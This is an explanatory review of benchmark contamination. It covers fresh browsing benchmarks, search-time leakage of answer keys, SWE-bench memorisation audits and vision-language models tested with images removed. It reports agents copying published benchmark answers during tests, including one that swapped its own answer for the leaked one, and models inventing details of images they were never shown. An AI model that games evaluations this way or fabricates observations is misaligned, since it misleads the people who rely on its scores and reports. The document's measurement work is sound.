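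One question began with an eight-minute documentary released in Britain in March 2026. It asks for the title of a film that one person both directed and starred in, and one of whose production companies is named after a 1970s budgeting method in which every cycle starts from zero. Reviewers retraced the evidence for every question and searched for older pages that could replace the recent ones. Three other people then tried to solve each question, and the researchers discarded it if anyone succeeded within 30 minutes.

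A question can contain a recent clue but have an older answer. Another question asks for a software product with a newly disclosed vulnerability, made by a Canadian developer whose name contains a word for a bird that builds a home. A model that knew the company could name the product without knowing about the vulnerability. Such successes must be rare, because every model in the closed-book test scored below 2%. According to The Decoder, the chart of these results covers nine models, which scored between 11% and 44.5% on the older questions in closed-book tests.

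The table compares scores with search tools on the two benchmarks. The scores are averages over four attempts, so they are lower than pass@4 scores. The last column is the difference between the first two.

| Model | BrowseComp (%) | LiveBrowseComp (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed 2.0 | 77.3 | 41.5 | 35.8 |
| GLM 5.1 | 68.0 | 33.9 | 34.1 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 62.4 | 31.7 | 30.7 |
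| GLM 5.0 | 59.0 | 28.5 | 30.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 60.6 | 30.5 | 30.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.1 | 43.2 | 28.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.3 | 41.4 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0 | 40.0 | 27.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 61.4 | 38.3 | 23.1 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 | 51.4 | 37.6 | 13.8 |

Fan and colleagues describe the drop as roughly 25 to 40 points, but the drops in their own scores range from 13.8 to 35.8 points and average 28.6. Two of the 11 models lost less than 25 points.

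The researchers attribute the drop to the loss of memorised knowledge, because people found the two benchmarks about equally hard. Human searchers, who had to spend at least two hours on a question before giving up, solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp ones. This comparison controls well for general difficulty, but it doesn't rule out obstacles that affect only the agents. All the agents used the same search service, which may cover obscure new pages less well than older ones. The researchers acknowledge that a different service might change the results.

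Memory does not seem to explain the whole drop, since the models that knew more BrowseComp answers did not always lose more. MiniMax M2.5 had nearly twice the closed-book score of GLM 5.1 (44.5% against 23.3%), yet it lost slightly less. Fan and colleagues also point out that agents solved a cluster of BrowseComp questions in very few turns, and that this cluster largely disappears on LiveBrowseComp. This could mean that the agents were checking answers they already suspected, or that they quickly found published copies of the answers.

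The claim that rankings changed depends mostly on one model. Fan and colleagues use a rank correlation, which equals 1 when two benchmarks put the models in the same order. They report 0.87 between BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH, and 0.74 between BrowseComp and LiveBrowseComp (the scores in the table give 0.77). DeepSeek v3.2 came last of the 11 models on BrowseComp and sixth on LiveBrowseComp. For the other ten models, BrowseComp predicted the order on LiveBrowseComp's fresh questions very well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.86 for BrowseComp-ZH.

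The scores also show that these agents can search. MiniMax M2.5 answered more BrowseComp questions from memory than any other model in the closed-book comparison. But it solved 28.0% of the LiveBrowseComp questions with tools, and memory can account for very few of those.

### Fresh questions written automatically

LiveBrowseComp is expensive to renew because it needs expert writers and several rounds of checking. Wang, Wang and colleagues automated this work to build EvoBrowseComp, which has 400 questions in English and 400 in Chinese. They had the model DeepSeek-V3.2 search the web for facts from 1 January 2026 or later, combine them with less well-known older facts, and check the resulting questions for shortcuts. They plan to update EvoBrowseComp every year, starting each time by running the best available models without tools and dropping the questions that most of them answer correctly.

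Claude Opus 4.8 did best, scoring 46.2% on the English questions with tools and 9.0% without. On the Chinese questions it scored 38.3% with tools and 14.0% without. It therefore retained 19% of its score in English and 37% in Chinese. The 14.0% score contradicts the paper's statement that scores without tools stay below 11%. Most other models scored under 5% without tools, and Kimi K2.6 scored zero in English.

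Training on the new facts is unlikely to explain all of this closed-book success. Claude Opus 4.6 correctly answered 6.0% of the English questions and 8.8% of the Chinese ones without tools. According to the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026), the public web pages in its training data go up to May 2025, more than seven months before the earliest of the new facts. The training data also included private sources, for which Anthropic gives no end date. Still, the model probably guessed some answers or narrowed them down from the older clues. Some answers are numbers or dates, which are easier to guess than names. Flawed questions may also have contributed, since human reviewers fully approved only 87.8% of a sample of 400.

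Wang, Wang and colleagues also compared three models' EvoBrowseComp scores with their published BrowseComp results and found drops of 22.8 to 28.4 points in English. The drops resemble those on LiveBrowseComp, but the comparison is weaker. The EvoBrowseComp questions may be harder, since people solved only 22% of them within two hours. The researchers had also discarded questions that all six of their screening models answered correctly, and those six included the three models compared.

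Each agent had a limit of 40 tool calls. On its maximum reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded that limit on 75.5% of the English questions and scored 16.5%. With less reasoning, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and scored 34.5%. A low score can therefore mean that an agent ran out of calls, even if it would eventually have found the answer.

The two fresh benchmarks also rank models differently. DeepSeek v3.2 beat GLM 5.0 by 37.6% to 28.5% on LiveBrowseComp, where agents could take 250 steps. On EvoBrowseComp, DeepSeek lost by 23.0% to 39.2% in the English half, and the two tied at 30.5% in Chinese. Fresh questions greatly reduce the advantage of a good memory, but scores still depend on each test's tools and limits as well as on search skill.

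### When the search engine finds the answer key

An agent can look up a benchmark's answers during the test once someone has published them, even if the questions are too new for the model to have learned the answers in advance. LiveBrowseComp and EvoBrowseComp are available on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. NIST distinguishes looking up answers during a test from training-data contamination and notes that it can occur even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

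Removing the search engine does not expose an agent that uses search to find a published dataset and copy its answers. The agent will fail without search, so the tool gain will be large and the benchmark will appear to be a good test of search.

The standard name for the problem is search-time contamination. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) measured it in three agents from the search company Perplexity, using questions from HLE, SimpleQA (short factual questions) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions). They flagged a question if the agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. This happened for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1.0–1.2% of SimpleQA and 1.9–4.2% of GPQA. In one transcript, an agent compared its own wrong answer with the published one and chose the published one.

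On HLE, Perplexity's most thorough agent, Sonar Deep Research, was over 20 points more accurate on flagged questions than on the rest. The flagged questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues reran them with Hugging Face blocked, and accuracy fell by about 15%. If that means percentage points, search-time contamination added about half a point to the overall HLE score, since 3.4% of the questions were flagged, and this matters only when two leading models have very close scores.

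Hugging Face is probably not the only source of leaks. When Han and colleagues restricted searches to pages from before each benchmark's release, scores on HLE and SimpleQA were lower than with ordinary searches, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE. Later pages evidently help, perhaps because some contain copies of the questions and others contain legitimate new information. On GPQA, neither the date limit nor removing search made much difference, so agents can answer most of its questions without the web.

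Checking addresses is a crude way to find leaks. For HLE, the code looks for the letters "hle" in a Hugging Face address, so it would also flag a dataset with "athlete" in its name, and it misses copies on all other sites. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined the contents of the retrieved pages. They ran Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model from Alibaba, on six medical benchmarks and distinguished three cases: the agent gets a search result that points to a benchmark or exam site, opens a page with the question's wording but not the answer, or opens a page with both.

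When search results included suspicious addresses, accuracy was higher on four benchmarks and lower on the other two. Opening a page that contained the answer had a much clearer effect. On MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions, the agent opened such a page for 507 of 2,089 questions (24%) and answered about 95% of those correctly. It scored 84.4% on questions where it saw only suspicious addresses. If it had scored the same on the 507, its overall score of 87.3% would have been about 2.5 points lower.

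Wang, Zhang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on 149 HLE questions. This matches the difference between the agent's overall score, 24.83%, and its score on questions with no suspicious addresses, 20.78%. But the agent opened a page with the answer for only three of the questions, so copying could have added at most 2 points. The remaining difference may reflect which questions led to suspicious addresses.

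An agent may also find a leaked answer that it didn't need. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from MedQA, another medical exam benchmark. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so the leaks can have added very little.

Anthropic reported a similar case in its own testing. In March 2026, it revised Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp scores after running an improved check for cheating. In a multi-agent setup, the check flagged 11 solutions that had reached the answer in an unintended way. Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions. The agents still answered eight of the 11 correctly, and the overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%. They probably found most of these answers by searching properly, though they may have known some already.

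## Coding agents without access to the repository

Coding benchmarks are especially vulnerable to leaked answers. Developers test coding agents mostly on bugs that programmers have already fixed in open-source software, so a model's training data may include the corrected code.

The best-known of these benchmarks is SWE-bench. Several groups have withheld the repository and tested what models already know about the tasks. Models can often name the file that contains the bug and sometimes write out part of the original fix, which is strong evidence of contamination. The effect on scores is less certain, but for recent models it seems to be several percentage points rather than most of the score.

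### How a SWE-bench task works

A repository contains the files that make up a piece of software and a record of past changes. Users report bugs in short texts called issues, and programmers fix the bugs by submitting sets of changes to the code, called patches. SWE-bench contains 2,294 tasks built from pairs of issues and patches in 12 popular Python repositories, including the web framework Django and the machine-learning library scikit-learn.

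According to Epoch AI, the agent receives only the issue text and the repository as it stood before the fix. It looks for the cause, edits the code and submits a patch. In one scikit-learn task, a user reports that the component RidgeClassifierCV rejects the setting "store_cv_values", even though other parts of the component depend on it. The agent has to find the component among hundreds of files and make it accept the setting.

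OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains the scoring. Each task has two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. One set fails on the old code and passes once the bug is fixed. The other passes before and after the fix, and catches patches that break something else. The agent's patch must pass both sets but doesn't have to resemble the original one.

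Most developers report results on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks that OpenAI selected from SWE-bench in 2024. Experts first reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks for vague descriptions and unfair tests. In *What's in a Benchmark?*, Martinez and Franch (2026) counted 133 entries on the public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified by September 2025, the best of which solved 76.8% of the tasks. By February 2026 the record was 80.9%.

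The tests are still imperfect. In one task, they import a function named "get_annotation", which the issue never mentions, so a correct patch that uses another name fails. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) also identifies a flaw in the benchmark's validation process that weakens the tests and can let a wrong patch pass.

Repository access is the critical tool for these tasks. A full removal test would run the hidden tests on a patch that a model wrote from the issue text alone. In the studies below, models produce only parts of the solution, so the results don't measure closed-book accuracy on SWE-bench itself.

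### Naming the faulty file

In *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025) gave ten models from OpenAI and Anthropic the issue text and the repository's name, and asked which file needed to change. An answer counted as correct if it exactly matched the path of a file in the original patch. The repositories contain about 760 Python files on average, so a random choice would almost never be right. On SWE-bench Verified, accuracy ranged from 60% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 76% for OpenAI's o3.

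Models can often work out which file is right from the issue text, without having seen the task before. The scikit-learn issue includes a line of code that imports "linear_model", which suggests the right folder to anyone who knows how the library arranges its files. Some issues give the file path itself. Liang and colleagues therefore scored the models again on only the issues with no file paths or import statements, and o3 still named the right file 70% of the time.

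The test was also run on tasks outside SWE-bench Verified. The table shows the four most comparable sets, with scores averaged across the ten models.

| Tasks | Number | Range | Average | Average without paths or imports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 60–76% | 67.0% | 58.5% |
| Other SWE-bench tasks | 200 | 57–71% | 63.5% | 56.8% |
| Newer issues from the same repositories | 217 | 43–59% | 50.0% | 39.0% |
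| Issues from seven other popular repositories | 245 | 46–56% | 50.4% | 37.4% |

These figures come from the paper's charts. Its text gives a higher range, 50–68%, for the newer issues and puts every model below 53% on the other repositories.

Liang and colleagues interpret these results as evidence of two kinds of memorisation. The first is memory of individual tasks, which they infer partly from models scoring higher on SWE-bench Verified than on the rest of SWE-bench. The difference is only 3.5 points, or 1.7 points without paths or imports, and could easily be chance with 200 tasks in the smaller set. OpenAI had also removed many vague issues from the Verified set, which should make its files a little easier to guess.

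A second possible explanation is that the models are especially familiar with the 12 repositories in SWE-bench, since they did worse on other popular software such as NumPy and PyTorch. But they did equally badly on newer issues from the same 12 repositories, where that familiarity should also have helped.

The important gap, between tasks in SWE-bench and tasks outside it, is 13 to 17 points, and 18 to 21 points without paths or imports. Contamination is a good explanation, because the SWE-bench tasks and their solutions have been public since 2023. But newer issues may also be harder because they concern files added or moved since the models were trained, or because the bugs that survive longest in mature software are in less obvious places. The newer issues were new only relative to the benchmark, so the latest models may have been trained on some of them.

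If the newer issues are a fair baseline, general knowledge and cues in the question account for about three quarters (50 / 67) of the models' success on SWE-bench Verified. A correct file name is therefore weak evidence that a model has memorised a particular task.

Agents that have the repository also tend to go straight to the relevant files. *RepoMirage* (2026) reports that GPT-5 looked at only one file in 53.8% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it solved, and at no more than three in 88.0%. GPT-5 may have remembered where the bugs were, but a keyword search can also lead an agent directly to the right file, and more than 80% of the tasks require changes to only one file.

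### Writing out the missing code

Knowing the fix requires much more than knowing which file to change. In a second experiment, Liang and colleagues deleted the functions (named blocks of code) that the original patch had changed and asked eight models to rewrite them. The models received the issue, the rest of the file and the names of the missing functions. The researchers measured what share of the five-token sequences in each model's version also appeared in the corrected original.

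Claude 4 Opus had the highest overlap, at 34.9% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 18.2% on newer issues from the same repositories and 13.9% on other repositories. OpenAI's o3-mini had 3.6% on SWE-bench Verified. Most models had lower overlap on the newer issues, so they evidently remember some of the older code.

However, a model may remember a function without remembering its fix, because a patch often changes only a line or two of a long function and the rest was in the repository before anyone reported the bug. Liang and colleagues therefore compared each model's version with both the corrected and the faulty function. On SWE-bench Verified, the Claude models' versions were a few percentage points closer to the corrected function than to the faulty one, while the difference for OpenAI's models was generally under 2 points. On the newer issues, the versions from all but two models were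 closer to the faulty function. The effect is small, but it is better evidence that models remember the fixes themselves, because models that worked out the fixes from the issue text should have been able to do so for newer issues too.

The third experiment was a recall probe, which asks a model to reproduce benchmark text or solutions that are not in the prompt. The models received only the code just before the faulty lines, with no description of the bug, and had to continue it. Liang and colleagues counted a task as compromised if at least one block of the model's code exactly matched the fix. The share of compromised tasks ranged from 11.7% for o3-mini to 31.6% for Claude 4 Opus.

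An exact match is striking when the prompt doesn't say that there is a bug, but less so if the matching block is one short line that follows naturally from the code above it. A patch with several blocks counts as a match if any one of them matches. Liang and colleagues report this probe only for SWE-bench Verified, and without results on newer code, it is hard to tell how many of the matches are predictable continuations.

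### OpenAI's audit

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. It had audited 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six software engineers reviewing each one. They found serious problems in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of these tasks. In most of those, the tests required either one particular implementation or features that the issue didn't mention.

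These faults made contamination easier to spot, because an agent that passes an unfair test may have information from outside the task. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests require a Django parameter named "edit_only", which the issue doesn't explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2 mentioned the parameter in its written reasoning and guessed that Django had added it "around 4.1 or 4.2" (the correct version is 4.1).

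OpenAI attributes this to knowledge of Django's release notes, the public lists of changes in each version. If so, part of the answer was in the training data, but the model didn't necessarily see the benchmark. A programmer who knew later versions of Django could have given the same name.

The 31 tasks make up 6.2% of SWE-bench Verified. The record score had risen by about as much over the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%, so contamination on this scale could distort comparisons between leading models. But OpenAI shows the reasoning for only one task and doesn't say how many others showed similar signs. An agent can also occasionally guess an unstated name, particularly one that follows the repository's naming conventions.

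OpenAI then searched for contamination more widely. For each task in SWE-bench Verified, it used GPT-5 to prompt GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview for details of the task. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns and could change its approach after each reply. Another model assessed how much new information each reply contained and rated the evidence of contamination from "none" to "strong".

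All three models reproduced part of a fix or a task description for at least some tasks. The published examples vary in strength:

- Gemini received only a task's identification number and a request for its text and solution. It gave a close version of the description and the exact change to a rule for valid usernames, in which a single symbol at the end of a pattern differs. It is difficult to explain this without contamination.
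- GPT-5.2 received the task number and a hint that the software shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. It named the right class and method, and wrote the exact condition from the fix, which also covers a missing password. The hint gave away much of the answer, but not the part about the password.
- Claude received a task number and a description of the change, and quoted a comment from the code word for word. However, the original patch had deleted that comment. Any copy of the software from before the fix would contain it, so the quotation shows memory of the repository rather than of the solution.

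GPT-5 had the original patch and the tests throughout, so it could steer the other models towards the answer. OpenAI had another model check the strong cases for leaked information, but any judgement of how much hinting is too much is imprecise. The models also had many chances to guess over fifteen adaptive attempts.

OpenAI published examples without an overall rate, so the audit shows that contamination exists but not how common it is. OpenAI also ran the procedure on a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and found cases that were "significantly rarer and less egregious", though it gave no numbers for the comparison.

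### Revealing the issue piece by piece

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure how common recall is. Human experts divided each issue in SWE-bench Verified into small pieces of information, ordered from general to specific. The model first received the task number and a few pieces, with no access to the repository, the fix or the tests. After each reply, the experts checked for correct details that had not yet appeared in the prompt. They then revealed more of the issue or asked the model for more specific evidence.

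The experts sorted the results into four categories: no valid recall, recall of the affected files or symbols (names in the code), recall of the logic of the repair, and recall of specific patch or test content. For every model they evaluated, more than 65% of the tasks showed what Chen and colleagues call clear evidence of leakage, and more than 18% showed recall of specific patch or test content. The study's main experiments use GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite.

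The 65% figure probably overestimates the share of memorised tasks, because it includes tasks for which the model only named the right file or symbol. In Liang and colleagues' tests, older models could name the right file for about half of the newer issues, most of which the models are less likely to have memorised. Chen and colleagues did not run their procedure on issues from after the models' training, so there is no baseline to subtract.

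The 18% figure is more convincing because patch and test details are harder to guess from a partial description. It also falls within the 11.7% to 31.6% range that Liang and colleagues found for exact continuations, although the models and methods differ. But once the experts had revealed most of an issue, a capable model might write the right line by solving the problem.

### Does recall raise the score?

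A model could recall a fix but gain nothing from it if it would have solved the task anyway. To find out how much agents depend on familiar material, Chen and colleagues altered the repositories without changing the software's behaviour. They rewrote the issue text and the code near the bug, reordered functions within files, and renamed files and code, so that Django's "QuerySet", for example, might become "LedgerSuite". The bug remained, and their software translated the agent's work back into the original names before the usual tests ran.

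The table gives the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that each agent solved.

| Model | Original (%) | Issue rewritten (%) | Names changed (%) | All four changes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6 | 44.6 | 37.2 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8 | 46.8 | 40.4 | 35.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 72.8 | 70.8 | 66.8 | 66.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 56.7 | – | – | 42.3 |

Gemini attempted only the 300 tasks with the strongest evidence of leakage, so its drop of 14.4 points isn't directly comparable with the other agents' drops. The four agents kept between 75% and 92% of their original scores.

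Changing the names caused most of the drop in performance, while rewriting the issue made little or no difference. The agents also took more steps, and in the two models analysed, over 80% of the extra steps were spent exploring the repository rather than editing or testing. In one Django task, familiarity with the original repository reduced searching but did not affect the result. The agent submitted the same patch both times, after 37 steps in the original repository and 217 in the altered one.

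This experiment can't distinguish memorising the task from knowing Django in general. A human programmer who had worked with Django for years would also be slower if someone renamed everything in it. The new names may also be worse. "LedgerSuite" describes a set of database queries less clearly than "QuerySet" does, so some of the drop could come from the code being harder for anyone to understand.

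Chen and colleagues tested whether the alterations make tasks harder to solve, using 110 tasks from after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The agent solved 19 tasks (17.27%) with the alterations and 19 without them, so they conclude that the alterations don't add difficulty. They may be right, but the test is too small to settle it. On SWE-bench Verified, the same agent lost 24% of its successes when the tasks were altered. A proportional loss here would have left it with 14 or 15 solved tasks instead of 19, and ordinary variation between runs could hide a difference of that size.

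In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) estimated which tasks' fixes had been in each model's training data, then compared scores with and without those tasks. They chose not to look for similarities between a model's patch and the original because a model can work out the same fix from the issue, and a model that remembers the idea behind a fix can write it differently.

BenchChecker first tests whether the repository was in the training data. It shows the model the beginnings of code snippets and counts how often the model supplies the missing word. It uses snippets that recur within the repository and have endings that are rare elsewhere and hard to predict from context. If n is the number of snippets, k the number of correct completions, and P₀ the success rate expected for a repository that the model has never seen, the probability of doing at least this well by chance is:

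p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) P₀ⁱ (1 − P₀)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

For example, if P₀ is 8%, a model should complete about 4 of 50 snippets from an unseen repository. It would complete 10 or more only about 0.6% of the time, so a result like that suggests that the repository was in its training data. (The actual procedure also gives more weight to rarer and less predictable words.)

The second step checks whether the fix was still in the public repository just before the model's training cutoff. Training sets usually contain recent copies of repositories, so a fix still present then was probably in the training data. Wu and colleagues tested the full procedure on open models with known training data. For StarCoder2, the procedure flagged 97.9% of the contaminated SWE-bench Verified tasks and wrongly flagged 9.0% of the clean ones.

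One leaderboard agent, based on Claude 4 Sonnet, had solved 384 of the 500 tasks (76.8%). BenchChecker removed the tasks whose fixes it classified as having been in the training data, which left 174. The agent had solved 122 of those (70.1%). The score of an older agent based on GPT-4 fell further, from 22.4% to 12.9%.

The remaining tasks were also harder, so not all of this is due to contamination. Tasks that the benchmark labels as taking more than an hour made up 9% of the full set and 15% of the remaining tasks. If the Claude agent had kept its original success rate at each difficulty level, it would have scored about 73.4% on the remaining tasks. The harder mix therefore explains around half of its 6.7-point drop. Fixes that disappear from a repository may also belong to complicated code that programmers keep rewriting, which would make the remaining tasks harder in ways the labels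 don't capture.

However, the method may underestimate contamination. The model's training data could have included a fix from an older copy of the repository or an online discussion, even if the code later changed. Some of the supposedly clean tasks would then be contaminated too, which would narrow the difference between the two scores.

Wu and colleagues emphasise that the best ten entries lost more than 20% of their original success rate on tasks labelled as taking one to four hours, but there were few such tasks. The Claude agent solved 14 of 42 before the filtering and 6 of the 25 that remained, so two more successes would have removed nearly all of its drop.

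An agent can also fail a task even if its model saw the fix in training. Wu and colleagues found 30 tasks that none of the ten best entries solved, although the fixes had probably been in the training data. In 16 of these, the agents looked for the bug in the wrong place, and in eight they fixed only part of it. One Django task needed a one-line change to a function that names time zones, but an agent edited a different function in the code for PostgreSQL databases.

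Wu and colleagues interpret such cases as the agent applying a memorised patch in the wrong place. That goes further than the evidence, because a fix can be in the training data without the model having memorised it. Either way, these tasks show that not every exposed fix should be counted as an undeserved success.

All ten entries solved 61 tasks whose fixes had probably not been in the training data. In 21 of them, the issue suggested the solution. The request in one issue was to raise a "ValueError" if a user gives a component an empty name, and the original patch does that. An agent can legitimately use such a hint, because the issue is part of the task, but solving the task this way is weak evidence that it can diagnose a bug.

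### Screening for memorised fixes

Some benchmark authors now check for memorised solutions before publishing results. *SWE Atlas* (Raghavendra, Dan and colleagues, 2026) introduced 284 tasks in which agents answer questions about code, write tests, or reorganise code without changing what it does. The code comes from public repositories, but software engineers wrote new problem statements. For the test-writing and reorganisation tasks, Raghavendra and colleagues compared the agents' submissions with the reference solutions and found "no clear evidence of solution leakage".

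This result is reassuring, but an agent can remember a solution and write it differently, a weakness that Wu and colleagues identified. False alarms are also possible, because 64% of the reorganisation tasks specify the new code's interface, so independent solutions will look alike in places. A match in something the task doesn't specify, such as the wording of a comment or an arbitrary name, is more informative.

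OpenAI recommends that benchmark authors password-protect published tasks and that developers filter their training data for canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that authors add to benchmark files so that others can find and exclude them. These measures would not have been enough for SWE-bench, because the fixes are also in the original repositories, which have no canary strings. Excluding every copy of Django, one of those repositories, from the training data would make a model worse at ordinary programming.

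OpenAI advised developers to report results on SWE-bench Pro instead for the time being. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 because many of the benchmark's tasks were broken, which is a different problem from contamination.

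## Visual questions with the image removed

Developers test vision-language models, which take images as well as text, with questions about photographs, scans, diagrams and videos. An image is an input rather than a tool, but the removal test works the same way. The visual question answering models of a decade ago got most of their points without using the image, and today's models can do something similar on much harder questions.

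*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan et al., 2026) tested four leading models on six benchmarks with the images removed, without telling the models. It reports that they kept, on average, 70–80% of the accuracy they had with images. Many of the questions clearly don't need the image. But this percentage includes lucky guesses, and it doesn't show whether the models use images when they have them.

### Describing an image that isn't there

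Asadi and colleagues first wrote 200 questions about pictures, on subjects from medicine to art, and sent them to the models without the pictures. When asked for the number on a licence plate, Gemini 3 Pro described a Texas plate reading BYR 3342. When asked which tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

They call it a mirage when a model describes visual content that doesn't exist and neither expresses doubt nor mentions the missing image. On average, the models did this on more than 60% of the questions. Adding a common evaluation instruction to base statements on the visual evidence raised the rate to 90–100% for most models.

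These questions have no right answers, so they measure only whether a model detects that the image is missing. The models described visual details in much the same way with and without an image, so a reader could not tell from the transcript which descriptions came from a real picture.

### How much accuracy the models kept

The main experiment used questions with stored answers from six benchmarks. Three are medical: VQA-RAD (radiology), MicroVQA (microscopy) and MedXpertQA-MM (specialist medical questions). The other three are MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, and two video benchmarks, Video-MMMU and Video-MME. The models were Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5.

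Each model received the same prompt with and without the images. The prompt named the dataset and referred to the image. On the multiple-choice benchmarks, it also required the model to select exactly one answer, so a model that detected the missing image could not decline to answer without violating the prompt.

Asadi and colleagues call the retained share the mirage score, which is accuracy without images divided by accuracy with them. Averaged over the models, the score ranged from 60% to 99% across benchmarks and tended to be highest on the medical ones.

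The retained share is hard to interpret without knowing the accuracy expected from chance. All 430 VQA-RAD questions in this test have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would get about half of them right. A model that scores 70% with the images and guesses at random without them would retain about 71% of its accuracy. That is within the reported average range, even though the model learned nothing from the questions.

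A tester should also check what a model would score by always giving the same answer. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image* (2026), a text-only model answered 55.3% of a set of yes/no questions correctly. Answering "no" every time would have scored 52.0%, so the model's score is weaker evidence of cues in the questions than it appears.

The table below covers the three benchmarks and three models for which Asadi and colleagues published counts. The last column is the ratio of the two accuracies after subtracting the chance floor from each. The floor is 20% for MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM, which have five options per question, and 25% for MMMU-Pro, which has four in this test.

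| Benchmark | Model | Without images (%) | With images (%) | Gain (points) | Retained share (%) | Retained share above chance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | GPT-5.1 | 43.8 | 61.5 | 17.7 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.9 | 63.5 | 18.6 | 71 | 57 |
| MicroVQA | Gemini 3 Pro | 32.1 | 68.8 | 36.7 | 47 | 25 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | GPT-5.1 | 43.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 | 67 | 52 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.2 | 65.9 | 16.7 | 75 | 64 |
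| MedXpertQA-MM | Gemini 3 Pro | 37.9 | 77.8 | 39.9 | 49 | 31 |
| MMMU-Pro | GPT-5.1 | 47.9 | 76.0 | 28.1 | 63 | 45 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 18.4 | 73 | 57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 36.4 | 55 | 35 |

Across these nine rows, the retained share averages 63% before the correction and 47% after it. Luck therefore explains part of the retained accuracy, but every model still did much better than guessing.

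The counts also contradict the claim by Asadi and colleagues that, for every model and benchmark, accuracy without images was greater than the gain from adding them. For Gemini 3 Pro, the gain was larger on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The counts come from a later part of the study, so they may reflect a separate run. If they are right, Gemini 3 Pro would need to retain about 90% of its accuracy without images on the other three benchmarks to average even 70%.

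MMMU-Pro removed questions that text-only models could answer, but newer models still score 45–50% without the images. Perhaps they know more, or the benchmark has since entered their training data.

### Questions that clinicians say need the image

A model can also answer correctly without the image through sound medical reasoning, because many medical questions describe the patient's history and symptoms, and a doctor could often make the diagnosis from those alone. *The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) tested models on image-based questions from two medical journals. Without the images, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, but only from 86.6% to 82.9% on questions from *JAMA*.

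They then selected 175 of the *New England Journal* questions that clinicians agreed needed the image. The text of these questions contains few clues to the answer and may only ask for the diagnosis. GPT-5 answered 66.3% correctly with the images and 37.7% without them, while random guessing would score 20%.

Most of that remaining success came from the answer options. When Gu and colleagues replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, GPT-5's accuracy without images fell to 20.0%. One explanation is that GPT-5 picked the option that had most in common with the others, which may often be the right diagnosis because question writers choose wrong options that resemble it. Another is that GPT-5 had memorised the questions. If the text only asks for a diagnosis, only the options identify the question, so replacing them would also stop the model from recalling the answer.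 This experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

GPT-4o scored 3.4% on the same 175 questions without images because it usually refused to answer. A score far below chance can therefore be a good sign. Because refusals lower the score, a low score doesn't prove that the questions are free of cues.

Another experiment gives direct evidence that GPT-5 does use images. Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, which they interpret as a sign of brittle reasoning. But a model that ignored the images would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 16.7% on the new version, so GPT-5 must have changed many of its answers because of the new images.

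### A chest X-ray model that never saw an X-ray

Asadi and colleagues also trained a model, without any images, to answer questions about chest X-rays. They used ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 four-option questions. Pal, Lee and colleagues (*ReXVQA*, 2025) had GPT-4o write the questions from radiologists' reports, without access to the images. More than a third of the questions are about which findings are absent.

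Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only version of Qwen2.5 with 3 billion parameters on 100,000 questions and answers from the public training set, with the images removed, then tested it on a private set of questions. They report that it beat all the leading vision-language models and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

This is the clearest case of dataset overfitting without leaked test items. The base model came out about nine months before ReXVQA, and the test questions were private, so the model could not have memorised the answers. It must have learned patterns that the training and test questions share. One such pattern might come from how radiologists write reports. They routinely note that a patient has no collapsed lung, for example, so "collapsed lung" may often be the right answer to a question about what is absent.

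Some of what the model learned, such as which findings are common, could be true of chest X-rays in general. Asadi and colleagues did not test the model on another chest X-ray benchmark, so it is unclear how much would carry over. But without the X-ray, a model cannot tell apart two patients with the same question and answer options, however much it knows about typical cases.

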